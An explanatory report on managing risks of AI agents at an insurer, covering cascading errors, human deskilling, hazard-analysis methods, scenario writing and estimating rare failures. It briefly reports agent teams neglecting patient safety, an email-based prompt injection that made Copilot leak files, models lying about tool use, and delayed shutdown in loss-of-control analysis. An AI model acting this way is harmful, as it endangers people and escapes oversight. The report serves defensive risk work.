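In a cascade, one agent's output becomes another's trusted input. Suppose the insurer divides its agent's work among three agents. The first reads the documents, the second assesses the damage and the third pays. The first agent misreads a smudged repair quote of £480 as £4,800 and enters it in a form. The second sees the figure in the form but not the smudge, and concludes that the hail damage is severe. The third pays because the quote and the assessment agree, although both depend on the same misread number.

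Errors can also spread from agents to people. During the 30 days of silent degradation, the insurer handled 120,000 claims and overspent by £1.2 million, or £10 per claim. An actuary who mistakes this for a rise in repair prices might add £10 to the expected cost of each of next year's one million claims. The forecast would then be £10 million too high, over eight times the original loss. As a result, the insurer might raise its prices and lose customers. Repairing the agent would not correct the forecast, because the wrong payments would still be in the claims history.

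An agent that behaves responsibly alone may be less careful in a team. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) documented this problem across 12 tasks. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) then investigated why it happens and what reduces it.

In their main experiment, Srinivasan and colleagues had agents build software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The goals were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. No program could achieve both, so the experiment showed which goal the agents would sacrifice. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight coders who could not contact one another. They ran each arrangement about 30 times on each of five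 Claude models.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points below that of the single agents' programs. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, agents built a news recommender that had to attract readers without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A firm therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

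Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group does less about a problem than they would alone. They had a language model read the agents' transcripts and record whether any agent tested the complete program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, teams did all three less often than single agents did. Coders tended to keep to their assigned parts even when they saw harmful results.

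Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average. After Srinivasan and colleagues adjusted for the three behaviours, the difference fell to 4 points. This is good evidence for their explanation but doesn't prove it, because something else could have influenced both the behaviours and the results. The model that read the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, which may have affected its judgements, although it had to support them with quotations. For the news recommender, Opus 4.7 was the only model for which the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap.

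Srinivasan and colleagues found that several obvious remedies did not work reliably. Reviews by separate agents, fellow coders or the manager did not consistently close the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the whole system's safety did not reliably help either. A group chat helped somewhat on the sepsis task with the two most capable models.

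In the most effective remedy, the manager wrote down the safety requirements before dividing the work and made one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any part of it. With this remedy, teams matched single agents on the sepsis task. On the news task, they came within a few points, except for teams using Opus 4.6, which remained 8 points behind. The written requirements did not make agents test more or find more problems, so the requirements probably helped by making each coder more cautious.

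Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and their main experiments were on writing software rather than processing claims. Still, the insurer could copy the remedy at little expense by writing a page on what counts as a correct payment and putting one agent or person in charge of the whole claim, with authority to stop or change any step. That agent or person would need to compare payments with the original documents, because the other agents' records may all repeat the same mistake.

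### Losing the ability to work without the agent

The insurer plans to have its clerks process claims by hand if the agent is unavailable for long. This is its fallback, a rehearsed way to keep a service running without the AI system. But while the agent handles the routine claims, the clerks get less practice, experienced staff leave and new recruits never learn the whole job. The risk register still lists manual processing as a control, although fewer people can do it each year.

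*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes how an accounting firm in northern Europe lost the skill of calculating depreciation on clients' buildings, machines and other assets after it began using specialised software for the task in 2008. The software was so reliable that the accountants stopped checking its reports, although they remained legally responsible for them. One employee attended outside training and was supposed to keep colleagues up to date, but the firm did not test whether those colleagues had kept their skills.

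In 2015, managers who did not realise how much the accountants depended on the software replaced it with a general accounting system. The trained employee left soon afterwards. Some months later, clients and the tax agency began to ask about figures that did not match. The accountants had left out a calculation because they did not know that the old software had been doing it. The firm had to hire consultants from the software's supplier to correct the reports, and its accountants relearned the work through compulsory training and practice cases. Their skills were clearly improving by mid-2017.

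Rinta-Kahila and colleagues relied on interviews about a single firm, so the case shows how a skill can disappear but not how often this happens. The accountants stopped checking because the software was so good, which suggests that a firm should worry about its fallback even if its AI system rarely fails.

Few studies measure people's skills before and after they use AI, and two from colonoscopy reached different conclusions. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, the share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% in the three months before the introduction to 22.4% in the three months after. The study was not randomised, so differences between patients or a change over time could explain the fall.

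In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no significant loss of skill among 13 doctors in Norway. They measured how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm before, during and after using AI. The rates were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% for the six experienced doctors, and 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3% for the seven less experienced ones, although three of those seven performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

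The two results may be compatible, because the Norwegian estimate for experienced doctors is uncertain enough to allow a fall from 28% to about 23%, as well as a slight rise. The studies also counted different kinds of growth. Neither shows what happens after years of reliance on AI, and neither involved a job like claims handling. The insurer therefore has reason to test its clerks' skills but no basis for predicting how quickly those skills will decline.

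The daily check would also give the clerks practice. If 20 clerks shared the 200 claims, each would work through ten a day without the agent's help. Once or twice a year, the insurer could time them on a batch of old claims and compare their speed and accuracy with earlier results.

Sánchez proposes similar tests for doctors, along with monitoring how often they override the AI, but notes that nobody has yet validated these measures. Overrides could fall because the agent has improved or because the clerks have stopped checking its work. The insurer could find out which by inserting a few known errors into the cases that clerks review and counting how many they catch.

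### Problems that no department owns

Each of these failures can look harmless to every department that sees part of it. Shelby observes that the teams responsible for AI model quality and the teams that keep services running rarely share a risk register. The table shows how the problem could arise at the insurer.

| Failure | What each department sees | Early sign |
|---|---|---|
| Silent degradation | IT sees a service that is working normally; finance sees an expensive hail season; purchasing has heard nothing from the provider | Four or more errors in the daily sample |
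| Cascade | Claims sees records that agree; actuaries see rising repair costs | Payments that match the agents' records but not the original documents |
| Loss of fallback | Human resources sees lower staff costs; IT has a written plan for outages | Clerks are slower or less accurate on old claims than they were last year |

The Basel event types don't solve this. The insurer could file the overpayments under execution, delivery and process management, but the actuary's mistaken forecast might lead to a poor pricing decision, which could count as strategic risk, and the Basel definition excludes that. The clerks' loss of skill has no event type until it leads to a financial loss during an outage.

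The insurer could make the head of claims, who is already responsible for duplicate payments, responsible for all three risks and require the other departments to send that person the relevant figures. If the actuaries then reported an unexplained £10 rise in the average claim, the head of claims could compare it with the number of errors in the daily sample before anyone changed the forecast.

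## How to find failures that are on no list

The head of claims can watch for silent degradation, cascades between agents and the loss of clerks' skills because somebody has already described all three. Each new row makes the register more useful but also makes it easier to believe that nothing is missing. Koessler and Schuett (2023) recommend taxonomies to reduce blind spots but warn that, without empirical data, a taxonomy can look complete when it isn't. Ziosi and colleagues repeat this warning. More data would help only partly, because some failures haven't happened yet, and Ziosi and colleagues list how to identify such failures systematically as an open problem.

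Engineers in aviation, chemicals and other dangerous industries have worked on this problem for decades. In a hazard analysis, they describe how a system works and ask what could go wrong at each point. Three of their methods can help the insurer find different kinds of failure.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts list the functions of a system or the steps of a process, work out how each could go wrong, and identify the impact and cause of each failure mode (*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*). For example, one step at the insurer is reading the date on an invoice. If the scan is smudged, the agent might read the wrong month, and an invoice the insurer has already paid would look new.

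The analysts then score each failure mode. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) applies FMEA to a clinical process with a machine-learning step, using scores for occurrence, severity and lack of detectability. Its scale for occurrence runs from below 0.01% to above 5%. Its scale for detectability runs from less than a 1 in 10,000 chance that a failure goes undetected to more than 1 in 5. Teams often convert the three scores to marks from 1 to 10 and multiply them to get a risk priority number. If the misread date gets 5 for occurrence, 3 for severity and 4 for lack of detectability, its number is 60. (These marks are invented.)

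The mark of 4 is right only if the checker usually notices the mistake. If one update makes both models misread dates, the mark should be 10, which raises the number to 150. An analyst could easily overlook this shared failure, because each row covers one failure of one part.

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that FMEA is unsuitable for AI because it is a technique for hardware, whose parts fail at random and at measurable rates. Software failures are systematic, meaning that they have a definite cause and recur until somebody changes the design. Khlaaf adds that focusing on parts misses failures that emerge only in the whole system. By contrast, *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* finds that a machine-learning system fits smoothly into an FMEA, although fully analysing a complex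 process can take a long time.

Each view is reasonable for a different kind of failure. The insurer can measure how often the agent misreads dates, so FMEA would help it decide which common faults to fix first. FMEA is much less helpful for finding failures that involve several parts at once.

### HAZOP and its guidewords

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is a method from the 1970s, common in process industries such as chemicals. A team divides the system into nodes, each with its own function, and lists each node's attributes, such as temperature or pressure. The team then combines the attributes with guidewords. For example, they combine "more" with "pressure" and discuss why the pressure in a tank might rise too high and what would happen next. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) describes guidewords as a consistent way to brainstorm departures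 from normal operation.

The table applies eight guidewords to one node at the insurer, the payment of an approved claim.

| Guideword | Possible failure |
|---|---|
| No | The agent never sends the payment |
| More | The agent pays £4,800 instead of £480 |
| Less | The agent pays £48 instead of £480 |
| As well as | The agent pays the customer and also sends them another claimant's letter |
| Part of | The agent pays for the repair but leaves out the hire car |
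| Other than | The agent pays the wrong person |
| Early | The agent pays before the checker has finished |
| Late | The agent pays weeks after the customer needed the money |

The risk manager would have thought of most of these without help, but perhaps not of "early". On a busy day the checker could fall behind, and payments could go out before it has compared them with previous ones. Both models would be working correctly, so testing each one separately would not reveal the problem.

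The number of combinations grows quickly. With six nodes, three attributes each and eight guidewords, the team has 144 combinations to discuss, which would take 12 hours at five minutes per combination. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) warns of this growth and notes that the results depend heavily on the analysts and how well they work together. A team with less time can use the structured what-if technique (SWIFT), which Ziosi and colleagues describe as guided brainstorming with "what if" questions.

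HAZOP also rests on the assumption that problems arise only when a system departs from its intended design. If the insurer told the agent to reject unclear descriptions, and the agent therefore refuses valid claims from people writing in a second language, it is doing what the insurer intended, so no guideword would lead the team to the harm. HAZOP is better suited to checking whether the right amount reaches the right person at the right time.

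### STPA in four steps

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats safety as a control problem. It examines who or what can change the system's behaviour and what information they act on. This can uncover losses that occur even when every part works. In an example from *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024), a spacecraft's legs vibrate as they unfold, and its sensors register this as a touchdown. The computer then disables the thrusters while the craft is still in the air. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives directions for people starting to use the method on real projects.

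The first step is to define the losses to prevent and the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to those losses. The insurer wants to avoid paying money it does not owe and failing to pay customers money it does owe. Either could happen if the agent kept deciding claims after its decisions became unreliable, so the risk manager records that as a hazard.

In the second step, the manager draws the control structure, a diagram of who can give commands to whom and what information comes back. The head of claims can start the agent, stop it or change its instructions, and receives a daily report of the errors that clerks found in the sample of 200 claims. The agent orders payments, and the checker can hold them. The provider can change both models but doesn't see whether the insurer's payments are correct.

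The third step is to look for unsafe control actions. STPA lists four ways a command can be unsafe, and the table shows each one for the command to stop the agent.

| How a command can be unsafe | Stopping the agent |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | The agent's decisions have become unreliable, but the head of claims lets it run |
| Somebody gives it when it does harm | The head of claims stops a reliable agent when too few clerks are available to replace it |
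| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The head of claims stops the agent after the bank has sent the day's payments |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The head of claims restarts the agent before anyone has confirmed the repair |

In the fourth step, the manager works out how each unsafe action could come about. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a formal structure for this step, partly to help beginners who get stuck and partly to help reviewers find gaps. A simple way to start is to follow the command and the information around the control structure. For example, the head of claims might let an unreliable agent run because they lack the authority to stop it, distrust the alarm, or never receive it.

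The last possibility leads the manager to a failure that the insurer had missed. After a hailstorm, thousands of customers phone, and the head of claims sensibly moves the clerks who sample claims to the phones. The daily report then shows no errors, because nobody has checked any claims. If the provider ships a faulty update that week, the head of claims sees no reason to stop the agent and, like the spacecraft's computer, acts correctly on wrong information.

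The insurer's register already listed the faulty update, with the daily sample as a control, but it had no category for a control that lapses while everyone is doing their job. The manager adds one, "lapsed controls", and looks for other cases. Clerks might also postpone their practice on old claims during a busy season, or approve held payments without reading them. An easy partial remedy for the hailstorm case is for the daily report to show how many claims the clerks checked, and for the head of claims to treat a missing sample as an alarm.

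STPA is therefore the best of the three methods for finding systemic failures inside the firm. It doesn't show which failures are likely, and it takes more practice to use than a list of guidewords.

### Trials on AI systems

Researchers have tried these methods on several AI systems. In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) carried out three FMEAs and three STPAs on software that turns text into images. They examined how training data was prepared, how the image model was combined with other models, and how artists used the product. To learn how people built and used such software, they held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed 8 people who had worked on it. Each analysis then took the lead researcher 10 to 12 hours.

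Rismani and colleagues had little information about the model, but they still found technical, social and ethical problems in the processes and interactions around it. This is encouraging for deployers, which rarely know much about the models they rent. But none of the six analyses was a full one, and the same person led them all, so the trial is weak evidence of what another analyst would have found.

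Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA and two related methods to a generic AI company whose engineers use a coding agent. They chose these methods because FMEA concentrates on single components and HAZOP assumes a well-defined process with a clear intention. One unsafe action they found with STPA was a shutdown order that arrives too late. This can happen without any component failing, for example when the person in charge recognises the danger but has to wait for approval, or when the warning sits in a queue.

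Carlucci and colleagues used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which traces how ordinary variations in people's work can add up, to describe a slower problem. Over several months, staff might grant exceptions to the rules and remove alerts that have never caught anything, while reviewers receive more work. Each change looks reasonable but weakens control. The insurer could detect this drift by counting exceptions and recording how many claims each clerk reviews.

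Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents and have not confirmed that any of these problems occurs in a real company. They also point out that different analysts would plausibly draw different control structures and find different hazards. The insurer can therefore have two people do the analysis separately and compare the results, since each is likely to find something the other missed.

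*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses steps from STPA to turn hazards into rules that software can enforce. In its example, an agent resolves clashes in a user's calendar. When a medical appointment overlaps with a meeting, the agent moves the meeting and emails the colleague, but the email reveals what the appointment is for. Reading the calendar and sending an email are each harmless, and the harm comes from combining them.

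To anticipate such problems, Doshi and colleagues listed everyone affected, what each of them values and what would count as losing it. They then wrote rules, such as a ban on emailing private details to people who are not attending the event. In a formal model of the system, an automated search quickly found ways to leak private data when the rules were absent and none when they were in force. The search covered only sequences of limited length in a simplified model, and the researchers had not yet built the software to enforce the rules in real agents. They recommend that this software be independent of the agent. At the insurer, for example, the payment system could block the agent's payments on any day when the clerks had not completed the sample.

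In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied the method to a published sketch of a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe. Mylius concluded that STPA can identify causes that less structured analyses may miss. None of these trials checked whether the predicted failures later happened in a working system, so they show that the methods can identify plausible new risks but don't measure how many real ones the methods catch.

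The insurer could ask a language model to suggest failures, as Carlucci and colleagues did for parts of their analysis, though they warn that such help can skew which failures people consider. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI-assisted hazard analysis tool and finds hazards in the tool itself. For instance, somebody could tamper with the system description to steer the analysis, or the tool could email a report that still contains unresolved errors. If the insurer used a tool that ran on its provider's model, the tool might also overlook the same things as the agent.

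### Starting from what the system can do

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) proposes a method for general-purpose AI, which has too many possible uses for anyone to list every harm. In its aspect-oriented hazard analysis, assessors sample the possible hazards by going through the properties, or aspects, of the system and its surroundings. The aspects fall into four groups: capabilities, such as planning; domain knowledge, such as expertise in computer security; affordances, which are the connections and settings that let the system act; and impact domains, where people, society or nature could suffer harm.

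Assessors then examine the aspects in three ways. In a bottleneck analysis, they take one aspect at a time, imagine it at the highest level plausible for the system, and hold everything else constant. Suppose the insurer's bank sends the agent's payments in one batch each evening. The relevant affordance is the agent's ability to send money, and its highest plausible level is instant transfer. A faulty payment would then go out within seconds, and stopping the agent at noon would no longer prevent the morning's payments. An accuracy test would not reveal this extra risk, because the agent would be no less accurate than before. The insurer would learn that it should repeat its hazard analysis before changing how the agent pays.

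Assessors also distinguish between harm through incompetence, where the system fails at something people want, and harm through competence, where it succeeds at something they don't want. An agent might cause the first kind by misreading a policy, and the second by writing refusals so persuasive that customers give up valid claims. The two can combine, as when the agent misreads a policy and then persuades the customer that it was right. Wisakanto and colleagues expect harm through competence to be the larger problem for advanced systems, and note that ordinary accuracy measures are better at detecting incompetence.

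Finally, assessors look at how pairs of aspects interact. Ten aspects form 45 pairs, which is manageable, but 120 groups of three. For these larger groups, Wisakanto and colleagues suggest working from known and imagined threats instead of trying every combination.

This method also depends on a taxonomy, so it could have gaps too. Wisakanto and colleagues say that the specific hazards in their taxonomy are only illustrations and that assessors must add others. But a list of what a system can do probably goes out of date more visibly than a list of harms, because the insurer knows when it gives the agent a new tool. The method is designed to cover threats to society, so an insurer with one agent could limit itself to the bottleneck analysis and a few pairs.

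### How to write a scenario

A hazard analysis produces short entries such as "the clerks stop sampling during a faulty update". To judge how bad this could be, the insurer needs a scenario, which is a detailed account of one way it could happen. The following scenario and its figures are invented.

On Monday 7 June 2027, hail damages thousands of cars in the region where most of the insurer's customers live. Claims double to 8,000 per working day for the rest of the month. On Tuesday, the head of claims moves the clerks who do the daily sample to the phones. On Wednesday, the provider updates the models behind the agent and the checker without notice. Both now treat some dented car roofs as beyond repair, and the agent pays for new ones. It overpays one in ten of the 4,000 extra claims a day, and the checker passes the payments. The clerks resume the sample on Monday 28 June and find 11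 errors in 200 claims. The head of claims stops the agent that evening, after the bank has sent the day's payments. By then, the agent has made 5,600 overpayments on hail claims in 14 working days.

The trigger should be a specific event with a date, so that every reader imagines the same thing. This scenario needs two triggers, the storm and the update, because in a normal week the update would have shown up in the sample.

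The path explains, step by step, how the trigger leads to the loss. The writer should check each step with somebody who does that job, since only the head of claims knows whether the clerks would move to the phones. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend tracing paths both forwards from the system's properties and backwards from the harm. Working backwards from 5,600 overpayments, the writer has to explain why nobody noticed them for almost three weeks.

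The writer should explain why each control fails. In this scenario, the checker has the same fault as the agent, and nobody is taking the sample. Finance notices that the average payment has risen but expects that after a hailstorm. Comparing with other insurers doesn't help because some of them use the same model. If the scenario omits a control in the register that could have stopped the loss, readers will rightly object that the scenario would never get that far.

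Duration runs from the first wrong payment to the last, and the writer should say what ends it. Here the wrong payments stop only because the clerks go back to sampling, so a second storm in late June would have prolonged the problem. The scenario should also cover the recovery, when the clerks have to find the 5,600 overpayments among 112,000 decisions.

The losses include the overpayments, the clerks' time, and any mistakes in next year's prices if actuaries rely on the inflated claims. Some customers may also have to return money they have already spent. The writer lists these kinds of loss and who would bear them, but leaves others to estimate the amounts and the likelihood.

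### Dark speculation

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) explains why the people who write scenarios should be different from the people who estimate them. The paper divides possible catastrophes into three groups: those nobody has imagined, those somebody has imagined but that have not happened, and those that have happened. A firm that learns only from experience has to wait for a catastrophe to happen. By writing scenarios, it can identify some catastrophes that nobody had imagined and prepare for them before they happen.

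The model for this is an exercise in US terrorism insurance. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, insurers have to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. The 2024 scenario was a car bomb that spread radioactive material over part of Atlanta. It specified the street corner, hour, wind and area of contamination, so an insurer could look up which of its policies covered buildings in the affected area. Insurers had to estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers.

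Carpenter and colleagues propose repeating such exercises for advanced AI and asking for probabilities as well as losses. In each round, an agency writes a new scenario and sends it to insurance underwriters, who estimate its probability and cost, taking real events into account. The agency then combines their estimates with those for catastrophes that have already happened and publishes the result.

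Having different people write the scenarios and estimate their probability protects against exaggeration. People who have spent weeks on a frightening story may come to think it likely, whereas underwriters who had no part in writing it can give it a probability near zero. Each extra detail makes a scenario less probable, because more things have to coincide, but it can also make the story more convincing. A hailstorm on exactly 7 June followed by an update on 9 June will almost certainly never happen, so the insurer's estimators should judge the wider class it represents, which is any period when the sample lapses while the agent is unreliable. The insurer could have the risk manager and some clerks write its scenarios, then ask two actuaries who were not involved to estimate how likely they are.

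Carpenter and colleagues also calculate what an organisation misses if it does not write scenarios. Let λ be the yearly frequency of an imagined catastrophe, ξ its average cost, and π the probability that the organisation would have taken it into account anyway. Then:

expected yearly loss left out = (1 − π) × λ × ξ

Suppose a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year and would cost £10 million, and there is a 25% chance the insurer would have considered it without a formal exercise. Without the exercise, the insurer would on average leave out 0.75 × 0.02 × £10 million, or £150,000, of expected losses a year.

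This formula measures the omission against the underwriters' own estimates, not against true losses. Carpenter and colleagues consider errors in the estimated losses but assume that they average out to zero. If underwriters consistently overestimated the cost of AI failures, an insurer that wrote no scenarios could end up closer to the right figure. The researchers acknowledge that imagined catastrophes cannot be checked against reality. They expect scenario writers to favour events that are dramatic or resemble past ones, and recommend diverse teams to counter this. They have not yet tested the whole procedure, and say the best test would be to try it.

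Scenarios can be useful even if the estimates are poor, because they can show what to change. Carpenter and colleagues look for pivotal points, where a different action would have prevented or reduced the loss. In the hail scenario, the pivotal point is Tuesday's decision to suspend the sample. If the clerks had continued it, they would probably have found the fault on Wednesday, and the insurer would have made about 400 overpayments on hail claims instead of 5,600. The insurer could keep the sample running by hiring temporary staff for the phones, and it can see that this is worth considering without knowing the probability of hail.

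### The objection that scenarios cannot bound AI risk

In *The Infinite Surface*, an article published by the Global Association of Risk Professionals, Yee-Sobraques (2026) argues that organisations cannot identify the ways AI might harm them and build controls around those scenarios. In Yee-Sobraques's view, AI is not a separate category of risk, because it amplifies all the others and creates more points of attack than anyone can list.

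The article supports this with five incidents. In one, fraudsters impersonated a finance chief on a video call and persuaded an employee in Hong Kong to transfer $25 million. In another, researchers showed that hidden instructions in an email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak a company's files. The others were a theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, Russian propaganda in the training data of language models, and a state-sponsored espionage campaign that used Anthropic's coding tool. According to Yee-Sobraques, the five had no entry point in common, and no single control would have covered more than one of them. The article therefore recommends that firms prioritize containment and measure their average time to contain an incident.

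Yee-Sobraques is right that nobody can list every entry point, and Wisakanto et al. and Carpenter et al. both accept that some failures will remain unimagined. This is a good reason not to assume that a set of scenarios covers all the risk. But all five cases concern deliberate manipulation, though the Copilot case was only a demonstration by researchers. The article classes failures of model quality as operational rather than systemic, although a fault in a shared model can affect many firms at once.

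Another problem with the objection is that a scenario can be useful without predicting the entry point. An analyst who uses STPA starts from the losses, which are far fewer than the entry points. The insurer's agent could become unreliable through a faulty update, an attack on the provider, or a new kind of electric car unfamiliar to the model. The insurer can't list all such causes, but a rule that the payment system sends nothing without a completed sample would limit the damage from any cause that produces enough errors for the clerks to notice. The risk manager found that rule by working through one scenario in detail.

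Faster containment would not have helped much in the hail scenario. The head of claims stopped the agent within hours of the alarm, but the first overpayment had gone out almost three weeks earlier. Average containment time also leaves out incidents that nobody has detected. If the insurer adopts this measure, it should record how long each incident took to contain, both from the first wrong payment and from the first alarm. It could measure the time from the alarm by running the hail scenario as an exercise, but to shorten the time from the first wrong payment, it has to know which of its checks stop when the clerks are busy.

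## How to estimate the likelihood and cost of a rare failure

The hail scenario explains how the insurer could make 5,600 overpayments, but not how likely this is or what it would cost. The two actuaries have to estimate both so that the insurer can decide how much to spend on preventing it and how much on preventing duplicate payments, which it can count. The actuaries have years of records on small errors but none on a disaster caused by the AI agent.

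### Why rare risks score low on a risk matrix

Many firms rate risks on a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against impact. In a five-by-five matrix, each risk gets a rank from 1 to 5 on both scales, and multiplying the ranks gives its score. The insurer uses these invented bands:

| Rank | Likelihood | Impact of one loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Less than once in 10 years | Under £10,000 |
| 2 | Once in 10 years to once a year | £10,000 to £100,000 |
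| 3 | 1 to 10 times a year | £100,000 to £1 million |
| 4 | 10 to 100 times a year | £1 million to £10 million |
| 5 | More than 100 times a year | Over £10 million |

Suppose the agent makes 500 small errors a year that cost £1,000 each. They rank 5 for likelihood and 1 for impact, which multiply to a score of 5. A failure that costs £100 million and happens once every 50 years ranks 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact, so it also scores 5. Yet the small errors cost £0.5 million a year, while the large failure costs an average of £2 million a year.

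A much smaller risk can even score higher than the large failure. A mistake that costs £12,000 and happens 12 times a year scores 8 (4 × 2), although it costs only £144,000 a year. This happens partly because the ranks are multiplied. Most bands start at ten times the level of the one before, so the ranks behave like logarithms and should be added. Adding would give all three risks a 6, which removes the reversal but still gives a £144,000 risk the same score as a £2 million one.

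*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) examines these problems mathematically. Typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%. They can give very different risks the same rating, and different people may rank the same two risks in opposite order. When frequent risks tend to be minor and rare ones severe, as is probably true of most lists of operational risks, a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. Cox also found little rigorous research on whether matrices improve decisions.

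Some critics would replace risk matrices altogether. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for fully quantitative assessment with probability distributions, and Huwyler wants firms to simulate their losses thousands of times instead of using a heat map.

There are also reasonable arguments for keeping the risk matrix. A group can rate thirty risks in an afternoon and show the result on one page. Discussing whether a risk is a 2 or a 3 may be more useful than the rating itself, because people share what they know. Defenders also object that critics study the matrix without considering the information people bring to it. Cox asks only that people use the matrix cautiously and carefully explain the judgements behind their ratings.

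The insurer can keep its matrix for common faults if it writes the estimated frequency and cost next to each score. It should take every risk with an impact score of 5 out of the ranking and assess it separately, so that a low likelihood can't push it down the list.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose the insurer runs the agent on 10,000 old claims and finds no serious errors. If each claim has a chance p of a serious error and the claims are independent, the chance of a clean test is (1 − p)^10,000. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.03%. The insurer can therefore be 95% confident only that the error rate is no higher than about 0.03%. At that rate, the agent could still make about 300 serious errors a year on the insurer's one million claims.

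The same calculation gives a handy rule for other tests:

highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 / number of trials without a failure

To bring the limit down from 300 errors a year to 3, the insurer would need a million clean trials.

The rule also assumes that the test claims resemble real ones. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, stress that test cases must be statistically representative of the inputs in use. A program may be reliable for one user and unreliable for another, and they knew of no way to predict its reliability in one setting from tests in another. If the insurer's 10,000 test claims all date from quiet months, the result is weak evidence about failures in the weeks after a hailstorm.

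Assuming independence is an even bigger problem when failures share a cause. All 10,000 test claims go through the same version of the model, so they provide no evidence about the next update. To judge that risk, the actuaries should count updates. If the provider has shipped 36 updates in three years and none was faulty, the highest plausible rate is about 8% per update (3/36), or roughly one faulty update a year. For a disaster that could happen in any year, the insurer would need about 150 years without one to show that the annual chance is below 2%.

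Finding and fixing faults helps less and less as testing goes on, because testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures first. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of a command-and-control system whose average time between failures rose from 289 to 1,054 units as total testing time rose from 6,380 to 74,364 units. Nearly 12 times as much testing made the system less than four times as reliable. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running time. Each repair can also introduce a new fault, so if the insurer rewrites the agent's instructions after a test, it can't simply add the old failure-free trials to the new ones.

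Computing power has made large tests much cheaper. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept this in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, but point out that other doubts then matter more, such as whether testers can trust their method of deciding which answers are right. If a clerk once approved an inflated invoice and the insurer treats that decision as the correct answer, an agent that makes the same mistake will pass the test.

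AI developers can make their tests more representative by replaying real use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes removing the old model's last reply from recent conversations and having a new model write a replacement. OpenAI used about 1.3 million conversations to predict how often its models would misbehave in 20 ways, such as lying about their use of tools. The predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.5, although the worst errors were roughly ten times larger. The method could not measure behaviour that occurred in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

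The insurer could replay last year's claims in the same way before it moves to a new version. At its volume, a rate of 1 in 200,000 is five errors a year, so the floor would matter only if those errors were enormous. OpenAI warns that past use may stop being a good guide after a major event or a change of season, and both conditions apply to hail claims.

### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

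A test that records only whether each answer was right doesn't show how likely the agent was to get it wrong. An agent may read a smudged £480 correctly in the test but misread it once in every 200 attempts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses such probabilities to forecast failures that have not yet appeared.

One forecasting method estimates the probability p that the model shows the unwanted behaviour on each test query, then converts p to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. Among the highest-scoring queries, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score tends to fall in a straight line as the score rises. The method fits a line to the ten highest scores and extends it to a larger number of queries.

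For example, suppose the highest score among 1,000 test claims is about −1.5, which corresponds to a 1.1% chance of failure. Suppose also that the share of claims above a given score falls tenfold each time the score rises by 0.5. The highest score among 100,000 claims should then be about −0.5, which corresponds to a 19% chance. The actuaries could expect to see a claim that the agent gets wrong about one time in five, although no claim in the test came close to that.

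Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. From at most 1,000 test queries, they forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true figure 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Underestimating is the more dangerous error, and a simpler method that extrapolated from the whole distribution did so 72% of the time. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when real queries differ in kind from the test queries.

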